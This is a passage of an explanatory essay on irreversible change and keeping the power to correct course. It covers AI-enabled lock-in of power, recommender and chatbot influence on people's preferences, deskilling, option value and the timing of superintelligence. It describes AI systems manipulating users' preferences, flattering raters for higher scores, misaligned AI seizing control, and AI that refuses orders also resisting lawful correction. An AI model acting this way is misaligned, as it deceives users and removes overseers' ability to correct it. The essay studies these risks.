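States that depend on oil revenue are a partial precedent. Many of their governments are poorly accountable to their citizens. Norway's is an exception, probably because the country was already a stable democracy when it found oil. This suggests that strong institutions can survive when a state comes to depend less on taxpayers. But Norway still needs its people to run the country, and the argument concerns a future in which a state wouldn't.

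Honest AI advisers could warn people while they could still vote to change course. Such warnings would help if the main problem were ignorance, but less so if every country could see the danger and none wanted to slow down alone. Kulveit and colleagues warn that the process could become irreversible before people feel they have lost much, because their incomes and comforts might keep improving for most of that time. They don't claim that it is already irreversible.

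### Whether permanent power is plausible

Past regimes that sought permanence have failed, which is an obvious reason to doubt that lock-in is possible. The Nazis promised a thousand-year Reich, and it lasted twelve years. MacAskill replies that past change doesn't guarantee future change, just as a roulette ball moves wildly and then settles in one slot. In his view, regimes fell because leaders died, heirs disagreed with them, new inventions upset their plans and foreign rivals attacked. Advanced technology could weaken or remove each of these causes. His argument is a good reason not to rely on the historical record, but it isn't evidence that lock-in would work, since nobody has ever built an institution protected in this way.

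Rivals and disasters might still bring such an institution down. Finnveden and colleagues claim extreme stability only for an institution that already has uncontested military and economic dominance. They argue that it could watch everyone else closely enough to stop them building competing forces, and could survive a volcanic winter with energy sources that don't need sunlight. The remaining threats would be alien civilizations and the eventual exhaustion of usable resources. The argument is weaker if several powers survive. MacAskill thinks each could entrench its own rule if defence became much easier than attack, though he concedes that defenders' advantages have so far always been temporary.

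The mechanism also requires AI that reliably pursues the goals its makers choose, and nobody yet knows how to build that. Finnveden and colleagues reply that if people kept building more capable systems without solving this problem, they might still lose their authority, to misaligned AI that takes control permanently. This reply depends on the disputed claim that misaligned systems would seek power and be able to seize it.

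Even if lock-in is feasible, people may not choose it. Finnveden and colleagues say they are arguing about feasibility. They allow that almost nobody might want an institution whose goals they could never change, and that people who reflected for long enough might come to agree about what is good.

MacAskill is more willing to forecast. He expects the variance in the value of the future, a measure of how widely the possible outcomes are spread, to fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or an AI takeover. Suppose the future will be either excellent or worthless, with even odds today. A fall of a third could mean that by 2100 the odds will have moved to roughly 79 to 21 in favor of one outcome or the other. It could also mean a one-in-three chance that events this century determine which outcome occurs, with the odds otherwise staying even.

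He bases the figure on his own judgement rather than a model. It is not a probability of disaster, because settling on an excellent future reduces the variance just as much. His main argument is that people in power have usually tried to keep it. He cites religious persecution in Tudor England and the purges of Hitler, Stalin and Pol Pot, and expects that rulers who could live indefinitely would have even more reason to hold on to power. These examples are good evidence that some leaders would try, but they provide little evidence about whether others could stop them.

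### Keeping the power to revise

Evidence from democracies suggests that acting early helps. In V-Dem's successful cases, countries halted the decline after about four years on average and had reversed it after about six. With the possible exception of Bolivia, no democracy has reversed a decline that lasted more than ten years. But some declines may last longer partly because the opposition was weak to begin with, so acting early might help less than the averages suggest.

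Independent courts and election officials also appear to help. Fair elections and independent electoral bodies played a part in nearly half of all U-turns between 2000 and 2023. Broad opposition coalitions often helped. Mass protests worked in many countries but led to harsher repression in others. Legislatures could do very little once a decline had started. Researchers compared countries that differed in many other ways, so these findings are better evidence of what accompanies recovery than of what causes it.

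Some countries have strengthened these protections in advance. Germany wrote the structure of its Federal Constitutional Court into its constitution, including the number of judges (sixteen) and their twelve-year terms, so that changing that structure requires a two-thirds majority in parliament. Norway has passed amendments to protect its judges. Bianchi and colleagues recommend such measures, but they are too new for anyone to know how they would hold up against a determined government. A country also has to adopt them while its court is still independent. If Poland had adopted a two-thirds rule after Law and Justice filled the Tribunal, the rule would have protected the party's loyalists.

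Davidson and his co-authors propose that developers train their AI systems to refuse to help with a coup, let outsiders inspect them for secret loyalties, and share powerful capabilities among several institutions so that no small group has sole access. They also want military AI to obey the law and not just its commander. These measures are meant to recreate the soldier's ability to refuse an order. The case for them is based on the history of ordinary coups and on reasoning about what AI would change, because nobody has yet had to use them against a real attempt. AI systems that can refuse orders must also still accept legitimate correction, since a system that won't obey an illegal order might also resist a lawful one that it misjudges.

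Formal authority is not enough if people have no practical alternative. Tran (2026), in *Who Can Change Course?*, gives the example of a government that has full legal control of a public service but can't leave its cloud provider without rewriting software, moving huge datasets and retraining staff, which is the entrenchment Collingridge described. Tran argues that evidence of a mistake must reach a body with the power to order a correction while a workable alternative still exists. Published indicators describe the resources of the United States, China and France fairly well, but largely don't measure whether any of these countries could correct or abandon a major AI system.

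The technology that could entrench a dictatorship could also protect elections. Finnveden and colleagues include democratic decision-making among the values that an institution could preserve, and note that liberal democracy may need some of this stability to survive. An AI system that stopped anyone from cancelling a vote would let people keep revising their decisions for as long as it worked. But its rules would still be a proxy objective written by people who can't foresee everything. If those rules defined a fair election badly, the system would prevent later generations from correcting the definition.

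## Whether people would still want to correct a change in their own preferences

People can keep full authority over an AI system and still leave a harmful objective in place, because the system has changed what they want. Correction relies on human judgement to notice harm. If using the system alters that judgement, people may regard a loss as an improvement.

Suppose a video recommender serves a user who enjoys variety. Because she tends to finish true-crime videos, the recommender shows her more of them, and after a year her tastes have changed. The table shows the ratings out of ten that she would give two feeds.

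| | Mixed feed | True-crime feed |
|---|---|---|
| Her tastes at the start | 8 | 3 |
| Her tastes a year later | 5 | 9 |

The company sees her satisfaction rise from 8 to 9, but judged by her original tastes, it has fallen from 8 to 3. If a suspicious engineer restores the mixed feed, she rates it 5, so the repair appears to have made things worse. The company could switch her back in an afternoon but has no reason to. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model of the loop excludes this problem because it assumes the human's utility function never changes.

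The same ratings could also describe a woman who has discovered a subject she loves, and the table contains nothing that would distinguish the two cases.

### Whose preferences should count

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, extend the standard model of reinforcement learning to cover such cases. The standard model scores every step with one reward function. They add a "cognitive state", θ, which includes the person's preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each θ has its own reward function, and the AI's actions can change θ as well as the world. A problem is *normatively ambiguous* if no policy is best according to every θ the person could reach, in which case designers have to choose which θ's preferences count.

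In the main example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories, which would turn him into a conspiracy theorist. Bob currently wants the system never to show him the theories, even if he later comes to believe them. Once he believed them, he would want the system to always show them to him.

One option is to score each step by Bob's preferences at that moment. The first exposure then scores −100, because he still objects, and each later one scores +100. With three or more steps the total is positive, so the best policy is to convert him. Recommenders trained by reinforcement learning generally work this way, since each click reflects what the user wants at the time. Carroll and colleagues also consider a simple case in which a person can move from one cognitive state to another but never back. They prove that if the second state allows a higher average reward in the long run, a system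 that plans far enough ahead will always cause the change.

Scoring everything by Bob's final preferences is worse, because the system can change his preferences in a single step and have his approval afterwards. Carroll and colleagues think the usual training of language models on human ratings resembles this, because raters judge a response after reading it and a model can get higher ratings by flattering them.

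Scoring by Bob's initial preferences protects him if he starts as a sceptic, but if he starts as a believer, the system keeps him one and pulls him back if he begins to doubt. A therapy chatbot built this way might encourage a patient's unhealthy habits of thought because he endorsed them in the first session. Retraining on fresh feedback may not help either, since someone in this position may ask to stay as he is.

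A system that serves people's initial preferences may still change those preferences. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would dislike being one. A system that serves his original ambition pushes him into poetry and keeps him there even though he is unhappy.

Designers could instead give every version of the person a veto. Carroll and colleagues propose that a system should act only if every reachable reward function rates the result at least as highly as that of doing nothing. This rule would let the system remove duplicate videos from the feed, because the user would welcome that with her old tastes or her new ones, but not fill her feed with true crime. It would also rule out much teaching and therapy, whenever some version of the person objects, and in Bob's case it would allow only inaction.

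Carroll and colleagues examine four more objectives, and each has its own flaw.

| What the system maximizes | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Satisfaction by the preferences the person would have developed without the AI | The AI can't help anyone improve on that path, and may still push people off it |
| Current satisfaction, on condition that preferences develop as they would have without the AI | Often only inaction meets the condition |
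| Satisfaction at the next step only | The system may choose clickbait, which wins attention now and loses trust later |
| Satisfaction by one set of preferences that the designers consider correct | Somebody has to choose the set, and serving it can still change the person |

Carroll and colleagues add that the same mathematics can describe influence that seems welcome. If the system took Bob running instead, and he hated the first run but loved the rest, many people would call it a success. So no one can tell from the numbers alone which influence is legitimate. The paper also assumes that designers know every reward function and how each action changes them, so the real problem is harder. Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously optimistic because people help one another acceptably without any theory of whose preferences count.

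Later work focuses on governing how a person changes rather than choosing one version of her. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) divide preferences into immediate wants, practical goals, identity and values. They want a person's values to develop in a way that she endorses on reflection, is based on good information and is "bounded against manipulation". A conflict between layers may be a warning sign. For example, if a user watches true crime until two in the morning and wishes she hadn't, her wants conflict with her goals, and a company could ask her about that. But there is no such conflict to detect if her goals and values change along with her wants.

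Limiting an AI system's influence on people's values is also difficult. If a designer limited the change in a person's values to one point a week on a hundred-point scale, the system could still move them 52 points in a year. A limit on the total change would prevent this, but it would also limit how much the person could learn from the system.

*Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) distinguishes legitimate changes in people's moral judgements, which an AI should follow, from changes it should ignore. Some people give different answers later because they have worked out what they think, while others are inconsistent. Designers need to know the cause of a change before they can choose the right technical treatment.

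### Whether changed views change back

Some shifts in values fade quickly. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026) asked 200 American adults to write advice on three real dilemmas and measured their values after each one. Before advising on the second dilemma, 150 of them talked with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, each instructed to help them think without recommending anything. The other 50 read a fixed AI-written summary. Compared with the people who read the summary, those who talked with a model moved 0.31 to 0.43 points on a six-point scale towards personal concerns, mainly achievement and power, and away from social ones. By the third dilemma, which nobody discussed with an AI, the difference had almost disappeared.

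Participants' ratings of the assistant did not predict who had shifted, so a company that relied on ratings would have missed the effect. Rahman and colleagues also describe an experiment by Teng and colleagues in which people chatted for five minutes with a chatbot set up to change their moral judgements, and the chats still had an effect two weeks later. Participants found that chatbot about as likeable and convincing as a neutral one.

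The best evidence about longer exposure comes from Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. In the summer of 2023, they randomly assigned active American users of X to either its algorithmic feed or a chronological feed of posts from accounts they followed, for about seven weeks. The study was completed by 4,965 people. About three-quarters had been using the algorithmic feed and the rest the chronological one, so the researchers could measure the effects of switching the algorithm on and of switching it off. The table gives the change in percentage points, compared with similar users who stayed on their original feed.

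| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Shares Republican policy priorities | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Finds the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Lacks a positive view of Ukraine's president | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Follows conservative accounts | +3.7 | +0.2 |

All the changes in the middle column were statistically significant, and none of those in the last column were. On an index of all the policy and news questions, switching the algorithm on moved people 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. Switching it off moved them 0.02 in the same direction, an estimate precise enough to make a full reversal unlikely. Neither switch affected which party people supported or how much they disliked the other side.

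The accounts people followed help explain the difference. Users who tried the algorithm began to follow conservative activists, and those accounts would have stayed on their lists if X had returned them to a chronological feed. They would then have seen 60 per cent more posts from conservative accounts than users who had never switched. X could in principle restore each user's old list too, but the users chose the new accounts themselves and might well object.

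In an earlier study, Guess and colleagues (2023) replaced the algorithmic feed on Facebook and Instagram with a chronological one during the 2020 US election. According to Gauthier and colleagues, this changed the political content people saw and reduced their use of the platforms but had no detectable effect on their attitudes. The experiment tested only the effect of switching the algorithm off, so it is weaker evidence than it seemed that feed algorithms hardly matter. We would expect the same result whether the algorithm had never influenced anyone or had influenced people in a way that lasted after it was switched off.

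The X experiment doesn't prove the second explanation, because nobody in it had the algorithm switched on and then off again. People who had chosen the chronological feed may differ from other users in ways the researchers couldn't measure, such as a stronger wish for control, and may react differently to the same posts. Leaving a platform altogether can also change people's views. Gauthier and colleagues cite a 2018 experiment in which deactivating Facebook reduced political polarization. Most plausibly, some of these changes can be reversed, but not just by switching off the algorithm.

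A change may be harder to reverse if the AI then learns from the people it has influenced. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, model a group of users who each have some evidence about an unknown quantity and also consult one AI system. The AI pools what all the users believe and reports the result. Each user treats the report as independent evidence, although it partly contains her own opinion, so she counts that opinion twice. The AI then learns her inflated confidence and passes it on to everyone. If N − 1 users trust the AI to degree λ₂ and it trusts each of them to degree λ₁, the group becomes certain of something false whenever

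(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

With 100 users, once trust in each direction is just above 0.1, further evidence doesn't correct the group's beliefs. However, the model holds trust fixed, and people may trust a pooled opinion less as the pool grows. Fact-checking and other independent sources also work against the loop.

To look for the effect in real use, Qiu and colleagues analysed a year of conversations between about 167,000 users and versions of ChatGPT. They measured the diversity of the moral, political and religious concepts in users' messages. Over the year, diversity fell among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5 Turbo. The trend in diversity turned downwards at all three model updates they could test. When they followed the most active users individually, all six of their measures pointed to a loss of diversity after updates, but only two were statistically significant. They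 call the evidence preliminary because something else may have changed on the same dates. A narrower range of concepts in users' messages also doesn't show that their beliefs have become impossible to change.

### Losing skill without changing values

A supervisor's judgement can get worse even if her preferences stay the same. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* reports their results for examinations done without the AI. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4 per cent of patients in the three months before the AI was introduced and 22.4 per cent in the three months after. The study was not randomized, so a change in the patients or the season could account for some of the fall.

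Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors before they had AI assistance, while they had it and after they lost it. The six experienced doctors found polyps of at least 5 mm in 28.3 per cent of examinations before and 27.2 per cent after, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Their results are compatible with anything from a 24 per cent fall to a 12 per cent rise. In the Polish study, the odds of detection fell by about 31 per cent. A modest loss of skill would fit both studies, though they counted different growths.

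A correction loop can handle such a loss more easily than a change in values, because the doctors still want to find adenomas and a hospital can count how many they find. If the rate falls, they would presumably agree that something has gone wrong and accept more practice without the AI. The woman with the true-crime feed has no similar sign that something has gone wrong.

### What a person's approval is worth

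In Aesop's fable, a fox that can't reach some grapes decides they are sour. The philosopher Jon Elster, in *Sour Grapes* (1983), used the story to explain *adaptive preferences*, which form when people unconsciously stop wanting what they can't have. If a woman who was never allowed to study says she never cared for books, her contentment may be a result of what she was denied. On this view, a person's approval of her situation can't show that nothing is wrong with it.

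Unlike the fox, the recommender's user can still find other videos. She would be closer to the fox's position if her friends had drifted away and the channels she used to like had closed. Even then, her new preference might be worth having. Donald Bruckner's *In Defense of Adaptive Preferences* (2009) argued that people often have good reason to act on preferences they have fitted to their circumstances. Someone who takes up swimming after an injury ends her running career may love it as much as she loved running, and it would be odd to call her deluded.

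Letting a person's earlier self decide doesn't work in general, even though the system hadn't yet influenced her. L. A. Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014) explains why, using the example of an offer to become a vampire. Everyone who has accepted says it is wonderful, but a human can't know what it is like, and the vampires' enthusiasm may be just a result of having become vampires. Having a first child raises the same problem in real life. The earlier self lacks knowledge that she could get only by changing, and the later self judges by values that the change gave her.

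The earlier self can also be wrong. A man who grew up despising a minority may work beside some of its members for years and become ashamed of his old views. Judged by his original preferences, this change is a loss, but nobody should want to reverse it. A lasting change isn't necessarily harmful either, since people also keep what they learn. Kanwal and Tran point out that educators and public health officials shape some preferences on purpose, and treat this as necessary rather than intrusive.

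A better test might look at how the change came about. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) distinguishes satisfying a preference that a system has induced from flourishing, which comes with commitments that people hold with good information, endorse on reflection and can still revise. The ashamed man probably passes this test, because he knows what changed his mind and could say why it was a good reason. The user might fail it if she learned that the recommender had chosen her videos only to keep her watching.

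This test is reasonable but hard to apply, because people reflect with the values they now have. Bob the believer could reflect for a week and conclude that he had finally seen the truth. Telling people about the influence may not help much. Rahman and colleagues describe earlier work in which a writing assistant favoured one side of a debate, and warning users did not reduce its effect on their attitudes.

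### Standards outside the person's present judgement

A company could record what users wanted before they started. If the user had written in her first week that she hoped to keep up with science and music, the company could show her the note a year later. The record can reveal a change that doesn't show up in ratings, but not whether the change was for the worse. It also covers only what somebody thought to ask, and asking people about their values can itself shift which ones they put first.

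A comparison group can show whether the system caused the change. Suppose the company keeps a random sample of new users on the mixed feed, and after a year 20 per cent of them prefer a single topic, compared with 60 per cent of everyone else. The recommender then accounts for about two-thirds of the single-topic users on the ordinary feed. The company still can't tell which users those are because, as *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) observes, nobody can see what a particular user would have experienced if the recommender had not intervened.

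The company also has to set aside the comparison group before launch. When Gauthier and colleagues began their experiment, most of their participants were already using the algorithmic feed, and random assignment could not restore the views they would have had without it. If nearly everyone uses a product, it will influence even people who avoid it, through their friends.

Prior consent gives the person a say in how she changes. Carroll and colleagues imagine that Alice, who has health problems, tells her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget that and order her a burger. If the assistant holds her to the first instruction, it respects her plan but overrides her current request. Prior consent is most convincing when the person understands what she is agreeing to, as Alice does. It is weaker for the changes Paul describes, which nobody can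 fully understand beforehand.

Consent to a review may be easier to defend than consent to a permanent rule. The user could agree when she signs up that once a year the recommender will return her to a mixed feed for a month, show her what she originally said she wanted, and then ask her to choose. A month gives her time to find out whether she can still enjoy variety, which a single rating of 5 on the first day would not reveal. She would still choose with tastes the recommender had helped to form, and if she went back to true crime, the company would have no good grounds for stopping her.

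## What caution costs, and when waiting is itself irreversible

A company that tests a new recommender on a small group for a year may avoid irreversibly changing millions of people's tastes. But if the recommender turns out to be good for people, everyone who had to wait has permanently lost a year of its benefits. Penalties on irreversible steps, requests for approval and questions to a mentor all cause losses of this kind. Since the 1970s, economists have studied when such losses are worth accepting.

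### The value of waiting to learn

In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), Arrow and Fisher asked how a planner should judge a project that would permanently destroy a natural area whose value is not yet known. Claude Henry published a similar analysis the same year. They found that if the planner will learn something before having to decide, preserving the area has an extra value, which economists call *quasi-option value*.

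Suppose a town can drain a marsh for farmland and earn 10 immediately. By next year the land will prove either fertile, which is worth another 20, or prone to flooding, which costs 30. The two are equally likely, so the expected value of draining now is 10 + ½ × 20 − ½ × 30, or 5. A planner who considered only this figure would approve the project.

If a survey will settle the question within the year, the town can wait and drain the marsh only if the result is favorable. The expected value of that plan is ½ × 20, or 10. By waiting, the town gives up the immediate benefit of 10 but avoids an even chance of losing 30, which is an expected loss of 15. Draining at once is therefore better only if the immediate benefit is above 15.

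This result depends on the loss of the marsh being permanent. If the town could refill it for free after bad news, draining now would be worth 20, twice as much as waiting. If refilling cost c, draining now would be worth 20 − c/2, which is still better than waiting as long as c is below 20.

If the town waited without a survey, it would face the same even odds next year but without the immediate gain of 10. Draining would then have an expected value of −5, so the town would leave the marsh alone and get 0. The survey raises the value of waiting from 0 to 10, and that difference is the quasi-option value. Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, distinguishes it from the option value used in studies of investment, which measures the net advantage of waiting. Here the net advantage is 5, which is the 10 from waiting minus the 5 from draining now. Confusing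 the two values would therefore make the advantage of waiting look twice as large as it is.

### Learning by waiting and learning by doing

According to the OECD's guidance on cost-benefit analysis, uncertainty and irreversibility are reasons to delay only if there is also an opportunity to learn more before the decision. If the survey has a probability q of settling the question, waiting is worth 10q, which is better than draining now only if q is above one half.

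Some harms show up only through use, so q is close to zero however long people wait. A small trial may then be better than either delay or full commitment. For example, the town might drain a tenth of the marsh, get a tenth of the immediate benefit, and see from the result how the rest would behave.

| Choice | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Wait and learn nothing | Never drain | 0 |
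| Drain everything now | 10 + ½ × 20 − ½ × 30 | 5 |
| Drain a tenth for good, then decide | 1 + ½ × 20 − ½ × 3 | 9.5 |
| Wait for a reliable survey, then decide | ½ × 20 | 10 |
| Drain a tenth that the town can refill free, then decide | 1 + ½ × 20 | 11 |

The reversible trial is better than even the reliable survey, because the town earns something while it learns. Wildavsky and Collingridge would have recognized this reasoning. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) applies it to AI, comparing a firm's options of deploying a system, running a limited pilot, or waiting. Waiting keeps the firm's options open and lets it see how the technology develops, but the firm can learn how to use the technology in its own work only by running a pilot.

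*Technology Speed Limits* (2026) considers a regulator who doesn't know how a company learns about its technology. If the company learns by scaling up, it may discover a danger only after making an irreversible commitment. If it learns as time passes, waiting delays the benefits. The paper proves that an adjustable cap on how fast the company may scale up gives the best worst-case guarantee. Among policies with that guarantee, it is the only one the regulator would never later want to abandon. The cap resembles Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's requirement that the robot move slowly relative to its supervisor.

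A small trial can miss harm that begins only past a certain threshold. If a marsh keeps absorbing floodwater until half of it is gone, draining a tenth as a trial will not reveal the flood risk. Similarly, a small trial of a recommender may not show that wider use would destroy a community. Expanding a trial gradually gives people more chances to notice such a threshold, but they may notice it only after crossing it.

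### When prevention is hard to reverse

Preventing harm can also involve permanent commitments. Pindyck (1998), in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, describes two kinds of irreversibility with opposite implications for when to act. If pollution lingers for decades, a government has a reason to act early. But if the government makes power stations install filters and the pollution then proves harmless, nobody can recover the money spent on them, which is a reason to wait.

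In Pindyck's main example, a policy costs $2 billion and ends emissions of 300,000 tons a year. Each ton in the environment does $20 of damage a year, and 2 per cent of the pollutant disappears annually. With a discount rate of 4 per cent, the policy prevents damage worth $2.5 billion, a net gain of $0.5 billion, so an ordinary cost-benefit analysis would recommend it.

But the damage per ton changes unpredictably, by around 20 per cent in a typical year, and may fall. Keeping the option to adopt the policy later is worth $0.78 billion, more than the gain from adopting it now. The government does better to wait until the damage reaches $32 a ton, twice the $16 at which the policy would break even. If the damage were twice as volatile, the threshold would be almost $60.

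Longer-lasting pollution lowers the threshold. If the pollutant never disappeared, Pindyck's formula would give a threshold of about $21, barely above the current damage, so the two kinds of permanence would nearly cancel out.

Greater uncertainty always favours delay in this model, because adopting the policy commits society to its whole cost, while another year's delay adds only one year's emissions. Pindyck concedes that treating the whole cost as unrecoverable may be extreme. His model also has no tipping point, so no single year's emissions can do disproportionate damage. He reports that Charles Kolstad found the prospect of faster learning to be a reason to pollute less now if a policy has no sunk costs, but that uncertainty can push the decision either way if some costs are sunk.

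The case for waiting to regulate is therefore strongest when a rule requires expensive, specialized equipment. It hardly applies to a rule that makes a company delay a release by a month, since a government can lift that rule with little wasted.

Sunstein argued in *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006) that regulators should be willing to pay to keep the option of preventing an irreversible harm, much as an investor pays for an option on a share. But he warned that precautions can also cause irreversible losses, so a principle that forbids such losses may forbid the precaution too. For example, a regulator might hold back a new drug until every side effect is known, to protect patients in case it is harmful. If the drug is safe and effective, some of the patients it would have cured die during the delay.

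### The deaths that delay allows

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, applies this thought to superintelligence, comparing its development to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. About 170,000 people die every day, and he expects that a well-aligned superintelligence could prevent most of those deaths by curing diseases and reversing ageing. His earlier writing on extinction was largely about the future it would destroy, but here he considers only people already alive.

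He assumes that they have 40 years left on average without superintelligence. With it, they would face the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old for as long as they lived, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If launching it has a probability x of killing everyone, launching now raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

That holds for any x below about 97 per cent. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would drop to 33 per cent.

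This calculation compares launching now with never launching. Bostrom doesn't recommend accepting a 97 per cent risk, because people could also wait while researchers make the system safer. In his basic model, the best delay in years is

(1/r) × ln[p × (m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

where p is the risk of launching today, r is the rate at which safety work reduces that risk, and m₀ and m₁ are the annual death rates before and after a successful launch. If the result is negative, the best choice is to launch at once. The table gives some of his figures.

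| Yearly fall in risk | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | No delay | No delay | No delay | 14.3 years |
| 10% | No delay | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Long delays make sense only when the starting risk is high and safety work makes fairly slow progress. A short wait is enough if the work succeeds quickly, and waiting has little benefit if the work achieves little.

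Bostrom also expects safety work to speed up once researchers have the finished system to study, then slow down as they run out of easier problems. In a more detailed version of his model, the best plan therefore often includes a pause of some months or a few years between building the system and deploying it widely. He sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". If researchers can test the system during the pause, the best plan is to launch sooner if it keeps passing and later if it keeps failing, rather than on a fixed date. This is another example of quasi-option value.

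The basic model's delays are too short because it gives everyone the same 1-in-40 chance of dying each year. In a world of 8 billion people, that would mean 200 million deaths a year, but the actual figure is 62 million, or 170,000 a day. Most people alive today will die decades from now, so far fewer people would die during a short delay than the formula implies. If the death rate is instead about 0.8 per cent, rising slowly as people age, the eight-month delay in the table becomes roughly ten years, and the risk people accept at launch falls from 19 per cent to about 7 per cent.

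The strongest objections concern whose interests count. In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström points out that many people care about future generations, and he doubts that the average person would accept even a 1 per cent chance of dying in an AI catastrophe for the prospect of living to 1,000. He argues that nobody should build superintelligence without the informed consent of at least a solid majority of the world's population, and criticizes Bostrom for not mentioning consent.

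In an online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one critic argued that counting only living people settles the answer in advance. The critic said that any earlier generation that reasoned this way would have gambled everything on a tiny chance of immortality, and humanity would probably have died out long ago. Bostrom replied that he doesn't endorse this view as the whole of ethics but thinks it may be part of a more plausible one. He added that governments already spend much more on their present citizens than on possible people in the distant future. The critic answered that caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to extinction.

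The critics are right that the conclusion depends heavily on this choice. Even so, delay is risky for people who care mainly about the distant future, because a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic could destroy that future while they wait. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, weighs the risk of launching AGI against such dangers. On this approach, people should keep waiting as long as another year of safety work would remove more risk than a year of other dangers adds. Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity, though he calls any such estimate very speculative.

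### A rule for both kinds of permanence

These arguments suggest treating permanent losses alike, whether they come from acting or from waiting. People should estimate the harm a delay would prevent and the benefit it would forgo, and wait if the harm is larger. They should count each loss as the harm of living with it or the burden of undoing it, whichever is smaller. If no one can undo a loss, the full harm of living with it counts. A good chance that AI will repair a loss later reduces the expected loss, but only in proportion to that chance. If a small trial is possible, people should compare it with both acting and waiting.

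In the marsh example, waiting for the survey avoids an expected loss of 15 and gives up 10, so the town should wait. Real decisions rarely come with such figures, but in some cases even rough estimates make it clear whether to wait.

The easiest case is an AI agent deciding whether to ask before it deletes a database. Suppose one deletion command in a thousand is a mistake, the data is worth $100,000, and asking the owner costs $1 of her time. If she always catches the mistake, asking averts an expected loss of $100, so the agent should ask. If a tested backup could restore everything for $200, asking averts an expected loss of only 20 cents, so the agent should go ahead. Under the rule, the agent asks for approval only before deletions that can't be cheaply reversed, so the owner also has fewer requests to read.

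Releasing a model's *weights*, the numbers produced by training and needed to run the model, is harder to judge. Once a company publishes them, people make copies, and a rollback like OpenAI's is no longer possible. A company that delays the release can still publish the weights later.

While a company delays releasing a model's weights, it can run the model as a service, a trial it can stop. This would reveal many ordinary problems but could miss harms that appear only when people retrain the model to remove its safeguards. During the delay, researchers and small firms go without a tool they could have adapted, and some of what they lose may be permanent.

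*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) models a version of this choice in which selected defenders, such as people who protect computer networks, get the model before the public. It compares the yearly loss from delay and the harm before release with the harm afterwards. The chance that the defenders have put the model to use after t years is 1 − e^(−μt), where μ is the rate at which they do so. If they need six months on average, the chance is 63 per cent after six months, 86 per cent after a year and 98 per cent after two. The second year adds far less protection than the first, but users lose out from the delay throughout. This favours a limited head start. It should be shorter still if attackers will soon have a similar model from another source, because withholding this one would then mostly delay everyone else.

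Pausing the development of advanced AI and continuing it could both lead to deaths, so permanence alone doesn't favour either. About 0.8 per cent of the people now alive would die during a year's pause. Even if superintelligence would have saved nearly all of them, as Bostrom supposes, and only living people count, a pause that lowers the risk of extinction by about 0.8 percentage points is still worth it. A smaller reduction is enough if superintelligence would save fewer people, or if future generations count too.

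Whether a year would reduce the risk that much depends on what people learn during it. Bostrom's reasoning favours pausing when researchers have a nearly finished system to examine. But the system might already be dangerous to test, and developers racing one another may be unable to stop at that point. If Yudkowsky is right that the first serious failure would be fatal, a plan to pause at the last moment leaves very little room for error.

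A pause can also have effects that outlast it. Bostrom warns that development might move to secret or military projects, or that chips and algorithms might keep improving, so that AI advances suddenly when the pause ends. A pause might also never end. He compares the people in charge to a swimmer who keeps putting off getting into cold water. If they are never very old or very ill, each successive group may have its own reasons to wait a little longer. He thinks this is most likely under a strict international ban, because development couldn't continue anywhere else. A leading company's solo pause ends once a competitor catches up.

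People can end a pause that lasts too long if somebody still has the authority to do it, but nobody could reverse an extinction. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* cites investment research warning that waiting counts as an option only if the firm will face a real decision later. A government that pauses AI development could meet that condition by naming in advance the tests a system must pass, the date of the next decision and who will make it.
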